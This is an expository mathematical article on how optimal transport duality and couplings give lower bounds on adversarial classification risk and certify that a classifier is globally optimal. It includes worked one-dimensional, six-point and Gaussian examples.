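# Optimal transport duality in adversarial binary classification, and how it certifies that a classifier is globally optimal

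## The classification problem when an adversary can move each point

Adversarial binary classification means sorting inputs into two classes when an opponent may alter each input slightly before the classifier sees it. Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to move one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. A duality theorem connects the two by equating the lowest error any classifier can achieve against this opponent with a quantity computed by pairing points from the two classes. If the quantity computed from some pairing equals a given classifier's error against the opponent, then no classifier of any form can do better.

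The problem became prominent because of neural networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, recounts that many trained networks change their predicted class after changes to an image that are too small to see on a display. Training against such changes helps only in part. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, cites figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One method reaches over 99% accuracy with no adversary, and another reaches 71% when the adversary may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255. Some of that gap may come from imperfect training, and some may be inherent in the problem, so that no training method could close it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, asked how much error an adversary adds that no algorithm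 can remove.

### The adversary and the error it causes

The data come in two classes, labelled 0 and 1, which make up shares w0 and w1 of the data, so w0 + w1 = 1. Inputs have distribution p0 within class 0 and p1 within class 1. The probability that an input from class 0 falls in the set S is p0(S), and where the distribution has a density, p0(x) is its value at the point x. A classifier gives every possible input one of the two labels, so the set A of inputs that it labels 1, called the decision region, describes it completely. The complement A^c gets label 0. A can have any shape and need not come from a neural network or any other family of models.

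An adversary with budget ε may move an input x to any point within distance ε of x, measured in a fixed norm such as ordinary Euclidean length or the largest change in any one coordinate. The classifier is chosen first. In *Adversarial Classification*, García Trillos and Murray (2020) make the usual and most pessimistic assumption, that the adversary knows the classifier, the input and its label before deciding on a move.

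Two operations on sets let us write this game as a formula. The expansion A^ε consists of all points within ε of A. The erosion A^−ε consists of all points whose ε-ball lies entirely in A. If A is the interval from 0 to 10 and ε = 1, the expansion runs from −1 to 11 and the erosion from 1 to 9.

Take an input x with label 0. The classifier errs if the moved point lands in A, and the adversary can bring this about exactly when some point of A lies within ε of x, which means that x belongs to A^ε. Such inputs make up a share w0·p0(A^ε) of the data. For an input with label 1 the adversary needs a point of A^c within reach, so it succeeds exactly on (A^c)^ε, and these inputs make up w1·p1((A^c)^ε). The sum is the adversarial risk of A:

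R_ε(A) = w0·p0(A^ε) + w1·p1((A^c)^ε)

The points outside (A^c)^ε form the erosion A^−ε, so the second term equals w1 − w1·p1(A^−ε). The risk is the classifier's ordinary error plus the share of correctly labelled data that lies within ε of the decision boundary. A classifier therefore does well against an adversary if it is accurate and little data lies near its boundary.

On a line, the simplest classifier is a threshold: label 1 for everything up to a point b, label 0 beyond it. The adversary then wins on class 0 up to b + ε and on class 1 from b − ε onwards. An example of Frank's gives concrete numbers. Both classes live on the interval from −1 to 1. Class 0 makes up a third of the data and has density (1 + x)/2, so it thickens to the right; class 1 makes up two thirds and has density (1 − x)/2. Integrating the two densities gives

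R_ε(A) = (1 + b + ε)²/12 + (1 − b + ε)²/6

as long as b + ε and b − ε both stay inside the interval. With the threshold at b = 1/3 the ordinary error is 2/9, or about 0.222. A budget of 0.1 raises the risk of the same threshold to about 0.269.

### Which label counts

The formula counts an error whenever the classifier's output at the moved point differs from the label of the original input. A rule that labels every original input correctly can therefore have positive risk. Suppose that inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and that the true label is 1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right. The rule that reproduces these labels makes no errors on unmoved data, but with ε = 0.1 the adversary can move a tenth of the data across zero, so its risk is 0.1. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that zero risk is possible only if the two classes are at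 least 2ε apart.

Error-region risk, the main alternative, compares the classifier's prediction at the moved point with the true label at that point. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has zero risk at every budget because it is correct at every point.

The names come from Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, who call the first kind "corrupted-instance" risk and prefer the second. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) makes the same distinction between "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball" risk, and also prefers the latter, because a classifier identical to the ground truth should have no risk. It acknowledges that constant-in-the-ball risk is easier to evaluate at an input, since this requires only that input's label and the classifier. Another reason to use constant-in-the-ball risk here is that when the classes overlap,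 the same point can have either label, so "the true label at the moved point" has no meaning without further assumptions.

This choice affects which classifiers count as good. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), when the adversary's budget is unlimited, the classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk is a constant function, which ignores its input. A constant classifier can also have the lowest risk at quite modest budgets.

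### Why small adjustments cannot settle the matter

Without an adversary (ε = 0), the error is a sum of contributions from separate points, so we can minimise each one on its own. The best classifier, called the Bayes classifier, therefore labels x as 1 if w1·p1(x) is larger than w0·p0(x), and as 0 otherwise. In Frank's example, it is the threshold at 1/3, where the two weighted densities cross.

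When ε is positive, a point's contribution to the risk no longer depends only on its own label. Relabelling one point affects every input within ε of it, because the adversary can move those inputs there. Frank notes that the risk then cannot be written in a form that can be minimised point by point, and one has to search over all sets A at once.

One natural approach is to take a plausible boundary and shift it a little. If the threshold moves slightly to the right, the adversary gains some inputs of class 0 near b + ε and loses some inputs of class 1 near b − ε. At the best position gain and loss must balance:

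w0·p0(b + ε) = w1·p1(b − ε)

This is the first-order condition. In the example, its solution is b = (1 + ε)/3, where the risk is (2/9)(1 + ε)². Shifts in either direction raise the risk, so the threshold also passes the second-order test for a local minimum. The classifier that labels everything 1 has no boundary for the adversary to exploit. It misclassifies all of class 0 and none of class 1, so its risk is 1/3 at every budget.

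| Budget ε | Threshold from the first-order condition | Its adversarial risk | Risk of labelling everything 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.269 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.433 | 0.376 | 0.333 |

The constant classifier has lower risk than the threshold once ε exceeds √(3/2) − 1, about 0.225. Above that budget, the threshold still satisfies every local test but is no longer optimal. At ε = 0.3, moving b right from 0.433 raises the risk from 0.376 to 0.393 at b = 0.7, where the adversary can cause an error on every input of class 0. Moving b further only reduces errors on class 1, and the risk falls to 0.333 at b = 1.3, where the boundary is too far from the data for the adversary to move any input across it. Testing only small shifts around 0.433 would miss this lower risk.

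In one dimension, Frank gets around this by listing all the boundary points that the local conditions allow, forming every decision region that can be built from them, and comparing their risks. This is practical when the boundary consists of a few points, but not when it is a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Lower bounds and couplings

A proof that a classifier is optimal must rule out a better one among infinitely many alternatives, and a lower bound on adversarial risk can do this without examining each one. Suppose we can prove that every classifier has adversarial risk at least L. Then any classifier whose risk is exactly L is optimal. If a classifier's risk is L + 0.01, it may or may not be optimal, but its risk is at most 0.01 above the lowest possible.

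The lower bounds in this subject come from couplings. The idea goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the least cost. As Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) explain in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, his formulation was too rigid because it sends all the sand at one spot to a single destination. If the whole pile sits at one point and the ditch has two separate holes, no solution exists. In the twentieth century Leonid Kantorovich allowed the sand at each spot to be split among several destinations. The resulting plan is a coupling, a joint distribution over pairs of points whose first members follow one given distribution and whose second members follow the other.

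For distributions on finitely many points, a coupling is a table of non-negative masses with prescribed row and column sums. Let class 0 have mass 0.6 at position 0 and 0.4 at position 3, and let class 1 have mass 0.5 at each of the positions 1 and 5. One coupling of the two is this:

| | Class 1 at position 1 | Class 1 at position 5 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class 0 at position 0** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
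| **Class 0 at position 3** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Column sum** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A cost function assigns a cost to pairing a unit of mass at one position with a unit at another, and the transport cost of a coupling is the sum of each mass times its cost per unit. If the cost per unit is distance, this table has a transport cost of 0.5·1 + 0.1·5 + 0·2 + 0.4·2 = 1.8. Pairing the classes at random, so that each entry is its row sum times its column sum, gives 2.6. In a two-by-two table with fixed row and column sums, the top left entry determines the other three, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows in general. Here that entry can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the transport cost falls steadily as it grows. The table above has the largest possible entry, 0.5, so 1.8 is the optimal transport cost.

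For the adversarial problem, the transport cost is 1 for a pair of points more than 2ε apart and 0 for a closer pair, since the adversary can bring two points at distance 2ε or less to the same place. With ε = 1, only the mass of 0.1 moved between positions 0 and 5 has a nonzero cost, so the total is 0.1. By the duality theorem, every coupling gives a valid lower bound on adversarial risk, and the couplings with the lowest total cost give the highest bound. In the one-dimensional examples that Pydi and Jog solved in 2019, guessing the right decision region was easier than finding a coupling whose bound matched that region's adversarial risk.

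### Two meanings of "certificate"

A coupling that matches a classifier in this way is an optimality certificate, which proves that no classifier has lower adversarial risk on the given data distribution. Most papers on robust machine learning instead use "certificate" to mean a robustness certificate, which guarantees that one classifier predicts the same class at every point within distance ε of one input x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines network verification this way. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard use as checking each input, accepting the prediction if the certificate holds and abstaining otherwise. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the guarantee holds.

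Neither kind of certificate implies the other. In Frank's example with ε = 0.1, the classifier that labels everything 1 has a robustness certificate at every input for every radius, because its prediction never changes, but it is wrong on a third of the data. The threshold at 0.367 is optimal for this ε, with a risk of 0.269, but it has no robustness certificate of radius 0.1 at any input between 0.267 and 0.467.

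## The duality theorem and how it certifies a classifier

The inequality behind an optimality certificate takes only a few lines to prove, but showing that some coupling always reaches the optimal adversarial risk takes more work. We assume the two classes are equally common (w0 = w1 = 1/2), which makes the argument simplest. Unequal weights require a modified transport problem, which García Trillos and Murray supplied.

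### Why every coupling gives a lower bound

If an input x of class 0 and an input x′ of class 1 are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε of both, so the adversary can move either input there. The classifier must give the midpoint the same label whichever input was moved there, so it errs on x if that label is 1 and on x′ if it is 0.

An input is vulnerable if the adversary can cause an error on it, and safe otherwise. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation count as vulnerable. The midpoint argument shows that, for any classifier, every pair of inputs from opposite classes within 2ε of each other contains at least one vulnerable input.

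Now let a coupling π draw pairs (x, x′), with x following p0 and x′ following p1. The probability that x is vulnerable is p0(A^ε), and the probability that x′ is vulnerable is p1((A^c)^ε). The expected number of vulnerable inputs in a pair is the sum of the two, which equals 2R_ε(A). Since each close pair contributes at least one,

R_ε(A) ≥ ½ · π(‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε)

The right-hand side is the matched mass of the coupling. It does not depend on A, so a single coupling bounds the risk of every classifier. For example, when ε = 1, the coupling tabulated earlier pairs 0.1 of its mass at distances greater than 2ε, so its matched mass is ½ · 0.9 = 0.45. The classifier that gives label 1 from position 2.5 onwards has exactly this risk, because its vulnerable inputs are class 0 at position 3 and class 1 at position 1, with weights 0.2 and 0.25.

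An example with six data points makes the rest of the theory easy to check by hand. Each point carries 1/6 of the data. Class 0 sits at 0, 1 and 2.5, class 1 sits at 1.5, 3 and 6, and ε = 0.5. Only three pairs of opposite class are then at distance 1 or less: 1 with 1.5, 2.5 with 1.5, and 2.5 with 3. Different couplings give different bounds:

| Coupling (class 0 with class 1) | Share of pairs within 2ε | Lower bound on risk |
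|---|---|---|
| 1 with 1.5, 2.5 with 3, 0 with 6 | 2/3 | 2/6 |
| 2.5 with 1.5, the rest in any way | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Partners drawn at random | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| In order from the left: 0 with 1.5, 1 with 3, 2.5 with 6 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier that assigns label 1 to values of 2 and above is vulnerable only at 1.5 and 2.5. Its risk is 2/6, which equals the bound in the top row, so no classifier of any shape can do better. All of this risk comes from the adversary, because the six points are distinct and a classifier could label them all correctly if there were no adversary.

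The bottom row shows that intuition from other transport problems can mislead here. On a line, pairing points in order is optimal when the cost is the squared distance or any other strictly convex function of the displacement. Here that pairing gives no information, because it spreads the displacement evenly and leaves every pair slightly more than 2ε apart. Under the threshold cost, an optimal plan brings as many pairs as possible within 2ε, however far apart the others are.

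### The theorem

Let D_ε(p0, p1) be the smallest transport cost under the threshold cost, that is, the smallest probability that any coupling gives to pairs more than 2ε apart. The best lower bound from couplings is then ½(1 − D_ε), and the duality theorem states that the optimal adversarial risk equals it:

R*_ε = ½ (1 − D_ε(p0, p1))

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal first proved the result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), and Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof later the same year.

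When ε = 0, the cost D_0 is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set, and the formula gives the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. When D_ε = 0, no classifier beats a constant one. Pydi and Jog show that this happens exactly when one can move all of one class onto the other without moving any mass farther than 2ε. In the six-point example, it happens once ε reaches 1.75, because the point at 6 must be matched with a class 0 point, and the nearest one, at 2.5, is 3.5 away.

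D_ε measures how well the classes can be told apart, but it is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog show this with three distributions, concentrated at the points 0, 2ε and 4ε respectively. D_ε is 0 between neighbouring distributions but 1 between the first and the last, because the adversary can make neighbours look alike but not the two ends.

One can also bound the risk through better-known quantities. The p-Wasserstein distance W_p is the p-th root of the smallest average of (distance moved)^p over all couplings. A pair more than 2ε apart has (distance/2ε)^p above 1, so D_ε is at most (W_p/2ε)^p, and Pydi and Jog obtain

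R*_ε ≥ ½ [1 − (W_p(p0, p1)/2ε)^p]

They think such bounds are often too loose to use. In the six-point example, W_1 is 7/3 and 2ε is 1, so the right-hand side is about −0.67, and it stays negative for every larger p.

The equality also depends on allowing every decision region. For a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, ½(1 − D_ε) is still a lower bound, but there may be no classifier in the family that attains it. Suppose class 0 has half its mass at 0 and half at 10, class 1 has all its mass at 5, and ε = 1. Points of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart, so D_ε = 1 and the optimal risk is 0. But any single threshold misclassifies at least one of the three points, and the best such classifier has risk 1/4.

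### From couplings to sets

Proving equality requires classifiers whose risk matches the best lower bound from couplings. These classifiers come from applying Kantorovich duality to the transport problem.

A haulier buys mass at each point x of class 0 for a price f(x) per unit and sells it at each point x′ of class 1 for g(x′). The owner could instead pay the transport cost c(x, x′) directly, and so accepts only prices that satisfy g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for every pair. The haulier's profit is the average of g over class 1 minus the average of f over class 0. Because the inequality holds for every pair, this profit cannot exceed the cost of any coupling. By Kantorovich duality, the highest possible profit equals the lowest possible transport cost.

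For a general cost, the best prices can be complicated functions. The threshold cost takes only the values 0 and 1, so we can replace the prices with sets. The argument below is the equal-weight form of García Trillos and Murray's argument, which follows a textbook by Cédric Villani.

1. Adding the same constant to f and g changes neither the profit nor the constraint, so we can assume that the highest value of g is 1.
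2. For a given g, the haulier wants the lowest purchase prices that the constraint allows, and f(x) is then the largest value of g(x′) − c(x, x′) over all x′. This lies between 0 and 1. Raising g as far as the new f permits puts g between 0 and 1 as well. The best f(x) is then simply the largest value of g within distance 2ε of x.
3. For each level s between 0 and 1, let B_s be the set where g is greater than s. The price f exceeds s exactly at the points within 2ε of B_s, which form the expansion B_s^2ε. Since a function with values in [0, 1] is the sum of its horizontal layers, the profit equals the average over s of p1(B_s) − p0(B_s^2ε).
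4. At least one level does as well as the average. The haulier loses nothing by using that one set B and charging 1 on B and 0 elsewhere.

The highest profit is therefore a supremum over sets:

D_ε(p0, p1) = sup over B of [p1(B) − p0(B^2ε)]

This is Strassen's theorem for the threshold cost. One half of it follows from a short argument. A set B holds a share p1(B) of class 1, and all class-0 inputs within 2ε of B lie in B^2ε. If B^2ε holds less class-0 mass than p1(B), the surplus must be matched with class-0 inputs farther away, at a cost of 1 per unit, so the total cost is at least the surplus. The other half is that the minimum total cost equals the supremum of these surpluses over all sets B. Dohmatob (2020), in *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*, calls it Strassen's marriage theorem, because it concerns whether each group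 has enough acceptable partners.

In the six-point example, D_ε = 1/3, and three sets attain this surplus. The set {6} holds a third of class 1 and has no class-0 point within distance 1. The set {3, 6} holds two thirds of class 1 and has only the class-0 point 2.5 within that distance, so its surplus is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The whole of class 1 has only the class-0 points 1 and 2.5 within that distance, so its surplus is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

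### From sets to decision regions

A classifier's risk does not yet have the form that appears in Strassen's theorem. With equal weights it is

R_ε(A) = ½ (1 − [p1(A^−ε) − p0(A^ε)])

Here the decision region shrinks by ε for class 1 and grows by ε for class 0. In Strassen's theorem, B stays the same for class 1 and grows by 2ε for class 0. The proof has to show that both expressions have the same supremum.

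Start from any set B and use A = B^ε as the decision region. Every point of B has its whole ε-ball inside A, so A^−ε contains B. Every point within ε of A lies within 2ε of B, so A^ε is no larger than B^2ε. Hence

p1(A^−ε) − p0(A^ε) ≥ p1(B) − p0(B^2ε)

This turns a best set B in Strassen's theorem into an optimal classifier, which gives label 1 to every point within ε of B and label 0 to the rest. With B = {3, 6} in the example, the points labeled 1 are those from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 5.5 to 6.5. This classifier is very different from the threshold at 2, but it is vulnerable at the same two points and has the same risk. The two classifiers disagree at 4.5, for instance, where the adversary cannot move any data.

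In the opposite direction, start from a decision region A and let B be its erosion A^−ε, the set of points whose whole ε-ball is in A. If x is within 2ε of B, some point z is within ε of both x and a point of B. Then z is in A, so x is in A^ε. This shows that B^2ε is contained in A^ε, so B gives a value in Strassen's formula at least as good as the one A gives in the classifier's.

Only this second direction, which restates the lower bound on risk in terms of sets, uses midpoints. It can fail without them. Suppose the inputs must be whole numbers, with class 0 at 0, class 1 at 1, and ε = 1/2. The points are exactly 2ε apart, so the threshold cost is 0 and the formula gives an optimal risk of 1/2. But no other whole number lies within 1/2 of either point, so the adversary cannot move them, and a classifier can label both correctly, for a risk of 0.

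Dohmatob states the requirement as a "measurable midpoint property", which means there is a rule, regular enough for probabilities to make sense, that assigns to each pair of points a third point halfway between them. Ordinary space with any norm has this property. So does any closed convex subset of it, such as the set of images whose pixel values can be any number between 0 and 1, but the set of images with whole-number pixel values does not.

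Two approaches avoid the need for midpoints. Bhagoji and colleagues define the cost by what the adversary can reach. A pair costs 0 if some point is reachable from both inputs, and 1 otherwise. In ordinary space this is the same as the threshold cost, and in the whole-number example it gives the correct cost of 1. Dohmatob also gives a lower bound that counts only pairs in which the adversary can turn one input into the other. If the adversary is limited by distance, these are the pairs within ε of each other. This bound holds in any space but can be much weaker. For example, if each class is concentrated on a single point and the two points are 1.5ε apart, the optimal risk in ordinary space is 1/2, but this bound gives 0.

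### How the two proofs differ

Pydi and Jog prove the duality theorem using Strassen's theorem and expansions of sets. They consider only closed decision regions, which contain their own boundary, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues allow every measurable classifier, that is, every region regular enough to have a probability. Every closed region is measurable, so the result of Bhagoji and colleagues directly implies only that the best closed region is no better than the best measurable one. Pydi and Jog point out that their proof shows the two are equally good.

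The two theorems also apply in different settings. Pydi and Jog work with distances and state their theorem for spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions, but their proof assumes that closed balls are compact, which is true only in finite dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues let the adversary choose from any non-empty closed set of outputs for each input, as long as these sets don't suddenly grow when the input changes slightly. They also prove that some classifier attains the minimum.

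The proof starts from an optimal coupling and follows chains of partners. The weak coupling in the example shows how a chain works. Its only close pair is 2.5 with 1.5, so the class-1 point at 3 and the other class's point at 1 are unmatched, meaning they have no close partner. A chain runs from 3 to the nearby point 2.5, then to its partner 1.5, then to the nearby point 1. Pairing 3 with 2.5 and 1.5 with 1 gives two close pairs instead of one. In an optimal coupling, no chain can join unmatched inputs of opposite classes, because re-pairing along it would lower the cost.

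The inputs that chains reach define a classifier. In the example's optimal coupling, the unmatched class-1 point is 6. Its chain ends there because no class-0 point is near it, so the resulting classifier gives label 1 only near 6. Starting instead from the unmatched class-0 point at 0 gives a classifier that assigns label 0 only near 0. Both classifiers have risk 2/6.

In the version of this theorem first submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a technical assumption in the proof forced the data distribution to be discrete, so the theorem covered at most countably many data points. A reviewer showed this in the NeurIPS referee reports for *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), and added that the lower bound on error held without the assumption. The current version of the paper replaces the assumption with the condition on the adversary's reachable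 sets, which norm balls satisfy.

The adversarial risk may not be defined for every region. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog show that a Borel set A, one built from open sets by countably many set operations, can have an expansion A^ε that is not Borel, so the probability of A^ε may be undefined. Extending the probability distributions to a larger family of sets avoids this problem. Pydi and Jog prove that, in ordinary space, the expansion of every Lebesgue-measurable region (one with a well-defined volume) is also Lebesgue measurable. If the classes have densities, it makes no difference whether the expansion includes its outer edge, because that edge has zero volume. These issues do not affect boundaries that arise in practice, but the paper reports that neglecting them had led to incorrect proofs in earlier theoretical work.

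"Primal" and "dual" have opposite meanings in the two literatures. In optimal transport, the primal problem is to find the minimum-cost coupling, and the dual is a search over prices or sets. Bhagoji and colleagues follow this convention, so they treat classification as the dual problem. García Trillos and Murray start from the classifier's problem and use couplings to certify its solutions, which is a standard use of dual solutions in convex optimisation. Bounds also reverse direction between D_ε and risk, so a coupling gives an upper bound on D_ε but a lower bound on risk, while a classifier gives a lower bound on D_ε but an upper bound on the optimal risk.

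### Building and checking a certificate

Pydi and Jog turn the theorem into a procedure with four steps:

1. Propose a coupling of the two classes.
2. Compute its cost, the probability of pairs more than 2ε apart. This is an upper bound on D_ε.
3. Propose a decision region A and compute p1(A^−ε) − p0(A^ε). This is a lower bound on D_ε.
4. Compare the two numbers. If they are equal, the coupling and the classifier are both optimal.

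One can find the coupling and the region by any method, including guessing, because the comparison in step 4 proves both optimal at once.

When the numbers differ, it helps to know where the difference comes from. Twice the risk is the expected number of vulnerable inputs in a pair, and twice the matched mass is the probability of a close pair. Subtracting one from the other gives

R_ε(A) − matched mass = ½ [ P(close pair, both inputs vulnerable) + E(number of vulnerable inputs in a far pair) ]

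where E takes close pairs to contribute zero. Neither term can be negative, so the difference vanishes only if both terms do. This gives the matching conditions for a certificate: **every vulnerable input must have a partner within 2ε, and that partner must be safe.** It does not matter how the coupling pairs up the remaining safe inputs.

Given a candidate classifier, we can use the conditions to look for a coupling. For the threshold at 2, the vulnerable inputs are 1.5 and 2.5. The input 1.5 must be paired with a safe input of class 0 within distance 1, and the only one is 1. The input 2.5 must be paired with a safe input of class 1, and the only one is 3. These pairings determine the optimal coupling. The weak coupling instead pairs 1.5 with 2.5. This uses two vulnerable inputs in one close pair, which accounts for the entire difference of 1/6 between the coupling's bound and the risk.

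The proof by Bhagoji and colleagues contains the same conditions, in the form of a requirement that g(x′) − f(x) equals the cost for every pair in a set on which every optimal coupling is concentrated. In optimisation, such conditions are called complementary slackness. Frank proves a later version that replaces the coupling with the distributions the adversary produces. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that this version characterises the optimal classifiers and the adversary's best distributions together.

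Since all optimal classifiers have the same risk and all optimal couplings the same matched mass, any optimal coupling certifies every optimal classifier. Consider the thresholds that give label 1 from some point b onwards in the six-point example:

| b | Vulnerable inputs | Adversarial risk | Excess over the bound 2/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1, 2.5 | 2/6 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
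| 2 | 1.5, 2.5 | 2/6 | 0 |
| 2.75 | 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1.5, 3 | 2/6 | 0 |

The coupling that pairs 1 with 1.5 and 2.5 with 3 certifies that the thresholds at 0.75, 2 and 4 are all globally optimal, since each is vulnerable at exactly one member of each close pair. Moving b gradually from one of these thresholds to the next passes through classifiers with higher risk.

A coupling that doesn't prove a classifier optimal still limits how far the classifier's risk can be from the best possible risk. The weak coupling gives a lower bound of 1/6, which shows that the threshold at 2 is within 1/6 of the best possible risk. That threshold is in fact optimal, so the whole gap between its risk and the bound comes from the coupling. The threshold at 2.75 also has a gap of 1/6, but under the optimal coupling, so that gap comes from the classifier. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish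 these cases, and telling them apart requires finding a better coupling or a better classifier.

### The finite case as a matching problem

For finitely many equally weighted points, the theorem reduces to a classical fact about graphs. The graph has a node for each data point and an edge between any two points of opposite class within 2ε of each other. In the example, the edges are 1–1.5, 1.5–2.5 and 2.5–3, and the points at 0 and 6 have none. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes, so it corresponds to the close pairs of a coupling. A coupling may also split a point's mass among several partners, but with n points of equal weight in each class, splitting never raises the best bound.

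A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. By the midpoint argument, the vulnerable inputs of any classifier form a vertex cover. Conversely, every vertex cover C yields a classifier that is vulnerable only at points in C. This classifier labels everything within ε of a class-1 point outside C as 1, and everything else as 0. The class-1 points outside C are therefore safe. A class-0 point outside C has no edge to any of these class-1 points, so it is more than 2ε from each of them, and the adversary cannot move it into the region labelled 1.

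The smallest number of adversarial errors is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, and the best lower bound from couplings is the size of the largest matching. By the König–Egerváry theorem, these two numbers are equal in every bipartite graph, meaning one whose nodes form two groups with edges only between them. Bhagoji and colleagues remark that their theorem is essentially this one for finite spaces. In the example, both numbers are 2. The smallest covers are {1, 2.5}, {1.5, 2.5} and {1.5, 3}, which are the sets of vulnerable inputs for the thresholds at 0.75, 2 and 4.

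A matching may not be the largest even if no edge can be added to it. The edge 1.5–2.5 blocks both of the others, so a procedure that greedily picks close pairs could stop there, with a bound half as high as the best. Matching algorithms avoid this by re-pairing points along chains like the one from 3 to 1. For points with unequal masses, Dohmatob gives a linear program for finding how much mass to send along each edge so that the least mass remains unmatched. This makes the bound computable for samples of real data.

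The equality can fail with more than two classes. If three points from three different classes all lie within 2ε of each other, the graph is a triangle. Its largest matching has one edge, but every classifier is vulnerable on at least two of the three points. The bound from pairs is still valid, but no classifier attains it.

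## Two Gaussian classes with the same covariance

When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, one can write down an optimal classifier and the coupling that certifies it. The coupling shifts each class as a whole towards the other, then pairs the mass where the shifted classes overlap.

### On the line

Let N(m, v) be the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and let Q(t) be the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) exceeds t. Suppose class 0 follows N(−1, 1), class 1 follows N(1, 1), and the classes are equally common. The Bayes classifier labels every point above 0 as class 1, and its error is Q(1), or about 0.159.

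If the adversary has a budget of ε = 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the vulnerable inputs are those of class 0 above −0.5 and those of class 1 below 0.5. Each group is a fraction Q(0.5) of its class, so the adversarial risk is Q(0.5), about 0.309.

To show that no classifier does better, Pydi and Jog slide the density of class 1 left by 2ε, which is 1 here. This gives the density of N(0, 1), which crosses the density of class 0 at −0.5. The area under both curves is one tail on each side of the crossing, or 2Q(0.5) ≈ 0.617 in total. The coupling undoes the slide within this overlap, pairing class-0 mass at x with class-1 mass at x + 1. These pairs are exactly 2ε apart, so their transport cost is zero. The leftover mass of class 0 lies left of −0.5 and that of class 1 lies right of 0.5, so no leftover pair is within 2ε. The matched mass is therefore ½ · 0.617 ≈ 0.309, which equals the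 risk of the threshold at 0.

The matching conditions from the previous section also hold. To the right of −0.5, the density of class 0 is the lower of the two curves, so all of class 0's mass there lies in the overlap. Every vulnerable input of class 0 therefore has a partner one unit to its right, above 0.5, where class 1 is safe. By symmetry, the same argument applies to the vulnerable inputs of class 1.

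For general means μ0 < μ1 and a common standard deviation σ, the optimal adversarial risk is

R*_ε = Q( ((μ1 − μ0)/2 − ε) / σ )

as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. The best threshold stays at the midpoint throughout this range, whereas in Frank's example it moved with the budget. By symmetry, the two densities in the first-order condition are equal at the midpoint for every ε.

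Once ε reaches half the distance between the means, shifting class 0 by μ1 − μ0 turns it into class 1 without moving any mass farther than 2ε. No classifier then has lower risk than a constant one, whose risk is ½. For larger ε, the midpoint threshold still satisfies the first-order condition but has higher risk than a constant classifier. In the example with ε = 1.5, its risk is Q(−0.5), about 0.691.

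Pydi and Jog extend the result to many dimensions for a Euclidean adversary and classes that spread equally in all directions. The coupling then shifts points along the line joining the means, and the optimal classifier gives label 1 to points closer to μ1 than to μ0. Classes with different variances need a more complicated coupling because their densities cross twice.

### Any covariance and any symmetric perturbation set

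Bhagoji and colleagues solve a much more general case. With the origin at the midpoint between the means, class 1 follows N(μ, Σ) and class 0 follows N(−μ, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the features spread and vary together. The classes are again equally common. The adversary may add any vector z with ‖z‖_B ≤ ε, where B is the unit ball of the adversary's norm. B can be any closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin and extends in every direction.

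A second way of measuring length takes account of the noise in the data:

‖y‖_Σ = √(yᵀ Σ⁻¹ y)

In one dimension, this norm is |y|/σ, the length of y in standard deviations. In higher dimensions, a vector of a given Euclidean length has a smaller norm if it points in a direction in which the data vary more. Without an adversary, the Bayes classifier has error Q(‖μ‖_Σ).

The adversary's best strategy comes from a convex optimisation problem that splits μ into a part z, which the adversary can cancel, and a remainder y:

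minimise ‖y‖_Σ subject to z + y = μ and ‖z‖_B ≤ ε

By the theorem, the optimal adversarial risk is Q(α*), where α* is the minimum. As in one dimension, the proof works by finding a coupling and a classifier that give the same value.

To build the coupling, we shift every input of class 1 by −z and every input of class 0 by +z, so that the classes follow N(y, Σ) and N(−y, Σ). Bhagoji and colleagues call this coupling "translate and pair in place", because it pairs mass wherever the shifted distributions overlap. If x from class 0 and x′ from class 1 end up at the same place, then x′ − x = 2z, so they started at most 2ε apart. The shifted distributions overlap by 2Q(‖y‖_Σ), so the matched mass is Q(‖y‖_Σ). Every allowed z gives a lower bound on risk, and the z that minimizes ‖y‖_Σ gives the highest.

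**The classifier.** Consider a linear classifier that gives label 1 when the score wᵀx is positive. The most the adversary can change the score is the largest value of wᵀz over all allowed z, which equals ε‖w‖_* in terms of the dual norm ‖·‖_*. In class 1 the score has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw, and class 0 is its mirror image, so the adversarial risk is

R_ε = Q( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖_*) / √(wᵀΣw) )

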